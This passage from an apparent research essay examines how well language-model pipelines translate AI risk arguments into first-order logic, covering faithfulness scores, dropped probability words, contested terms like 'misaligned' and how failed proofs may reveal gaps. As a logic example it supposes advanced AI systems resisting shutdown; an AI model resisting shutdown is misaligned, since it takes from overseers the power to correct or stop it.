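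It is harder to say how well the rewriting preserves the original argument, because Ryu and colleagues report which of two systems a language model found more faithful, not the share of arguments that came out right. Results for an older version of the system suggest that faithfulness depends on the kind of text. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), people gave that version an average of 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on reviewers' criticisms of AI papers. On the later study's debate arguments, the same version turned 81% of the inductive arguments, which generalise from examples, into deductive ones. According to GPT-5.2, it also misrepresented premises in 44% of its reconstructions and left out essential ones in 20%.

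Both versions keep revising an argument until it passes the solver, so every reconstruction passed. A perfect validity score therefore doesn't rule out badly distorted premises. AI risk essays, with their forecasts and analogies, are probably more like the debate arguments than like criticisms of a technical paper.

### How AI risk prose differs from test sentences

The test sentences behind the published scores are mostly short, self-contained and free of controversy. AI risk prose differs in several ways, most of which should lower accuracy:

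| Difference | Likely effect on the translation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long texts | More chances for error, and more wordings of the same idea | Lower |
| "Likely" and "could" | First-order logic has no symbol for them, so a translator may drop them | Lower |
| Contested terms | One predicate may cover several meanings | Lower |
| No supplied vocabulary | The model has to decide which phrases mean the same | Lower |
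| Parables and analogies | The premises have to be guessed | Lower |
| Numbered premises, in some texts | Someone has already done part of the work | Higher |
| A well-known argument | The model may know what the author means, or may substitute a standard version | Either |

The word "likely" is especially troublesome because claims that use it can't be reliably chained together. If advanced AI systems are likely to pursue goals, and things that pursue goals are likely to resist shutdown, it doesn't follow that advanced AI systems are likely to resist shutdown. They might be a small minority of the things that pursue goals, and most of them might not resist. A translation that drops "likely" from both premises and the conclusion turns this invalid argument into a valid one.

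A translator could keep the probabilities outside the formulas and attach one to each premise. If the argument is valid, the chance that its conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that its premises are false. This guarantee weakens quickly as premises are added. With ten premises that are each 95% likely, it ensures only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely.

Many writers on AI risk assign probabilities to their premises. *The Basic Case For Doom* gives its four premises odds of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%, so its author thinks the conclusion is probably false. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of Carlsmith's report, says that Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his steps to get a risk of about 5% by 2070, and later raised the estimate to over 10%. A pipeline that reported only that either argument's conclusion was "true" would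 give readers almost the opposite impression from the one the author intended.

Contested terms can make an argument look valid when it isn't. Thorstad collects several definitions of "misaligned", some about an AI's goals and others about its behaviour. On a loose definition, a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. It is plausible that companies will deploy AI that is misaligned in this sense, but much less plausible that every such system would try to disempower humanity. An argument that uses the loose meaning in one premise and a much stronger one in the next will still be formally valid if both are translated with the predicate Misaligned(x).

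Some texts contain few sentences to translate. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for relying on parables and not laying out its premises clearly. Mechanize is an AI company with an interest in the dispute, but if its description is fair, a translator would have to decide what each story is meant to establish before writing any formulas, and two careful readers might well disagree.

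Models were probably trained on many versions of the well-known AI risk arguments, which should help them interpret vague sentences. But they may also change an unusual version of an argument to a more familiar one without being asked, as Gemini did when it restored the original numbers in altered mathematical proofs.

### What a failed proof could reveal

On the hopeful view, failed proofs show people where their arguments have gaps. In the shutdown argument, the prover stopped exactly where a philosopher had found a real dispute. The *Discussion* chapter of the AMTAIR project similarly reports from experience that when the system failed to distinguish a claim that supported another from one that was merely related to it, the original text had often left this unclear. The chapter gives no figure for how often this happened.

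Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which he sketched in logical notation in 1970, is a stronger example from philosophy. *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) recounts that Gödel's axioms contradict each other unless a definition is repaired. Another problem was in a footnote, which allows positive properties to be combined in "any number". If that number can be zero, three questions that Benzmüller and the logician Dana Scott had left open in their notes on the argument have answers too easy to be convincing. Benzmüller required at least two different properties and settled the questions again, with every theorem checked in two proof assistants. Few readers of ordinary prose would have asked whether "any number" includes zero. But Gödel had already written his axioms in symbols, and logicians had studied them for decades, so this success is weak evidence about translating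 an essay.

A sceptic can reply that most failed proofs will have more mundane causes, such as mistranslation. In a simple example, 100 arguments have ten sentences each, half the arguments are valid as written, and a mistranslation always breaks a proof and never creates one. At 94% accuracy per sentence, proofs fail for all 50 invalid arguments and 23 of the valid ones, so mistranslation causes almost a third of the failures. That share rises to almost half at 74.2% accuracy and falls to about one in eleven at 99%.

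Hardly any ordinary arguments are valid as written. If 41% of an argument's premises are unstated, as in Ryu and colleagues' collection, a prover will nearly always return "unknown", which by itself doesn't distinguish a good argument from a bad one. It is more useful to know which premises are missing. The average argument in the collection is missing about three, and a reader still has to work out which of them anyone would dispute.

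Filling the gaps automatically doesn't settle that either, since any argument becomes valid with the right added premise. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which reconstructs political arguments this way, therefore treats entailment as "only a mechanical completeness check". The final version of the abortion argument depends on the premise that if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. Opponents of abortion would reject this premise at once or deny that the two are relevantly similar, and the solver cannot assess either objection.

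Thorstad also found the gap in the argument about power without using a prover, by comparing two similar claims and asking whether one implied the other. A prover would help by doing this for many texts, including ones that no philosopher has time to read closely. Researchers could test whether it can by collecting AI risk arguments in which critics have already identified a disputed step, having a pipeline translate the original prose, and counting how often the proof fails at that step, fails somewhere harmless, or succeeds.
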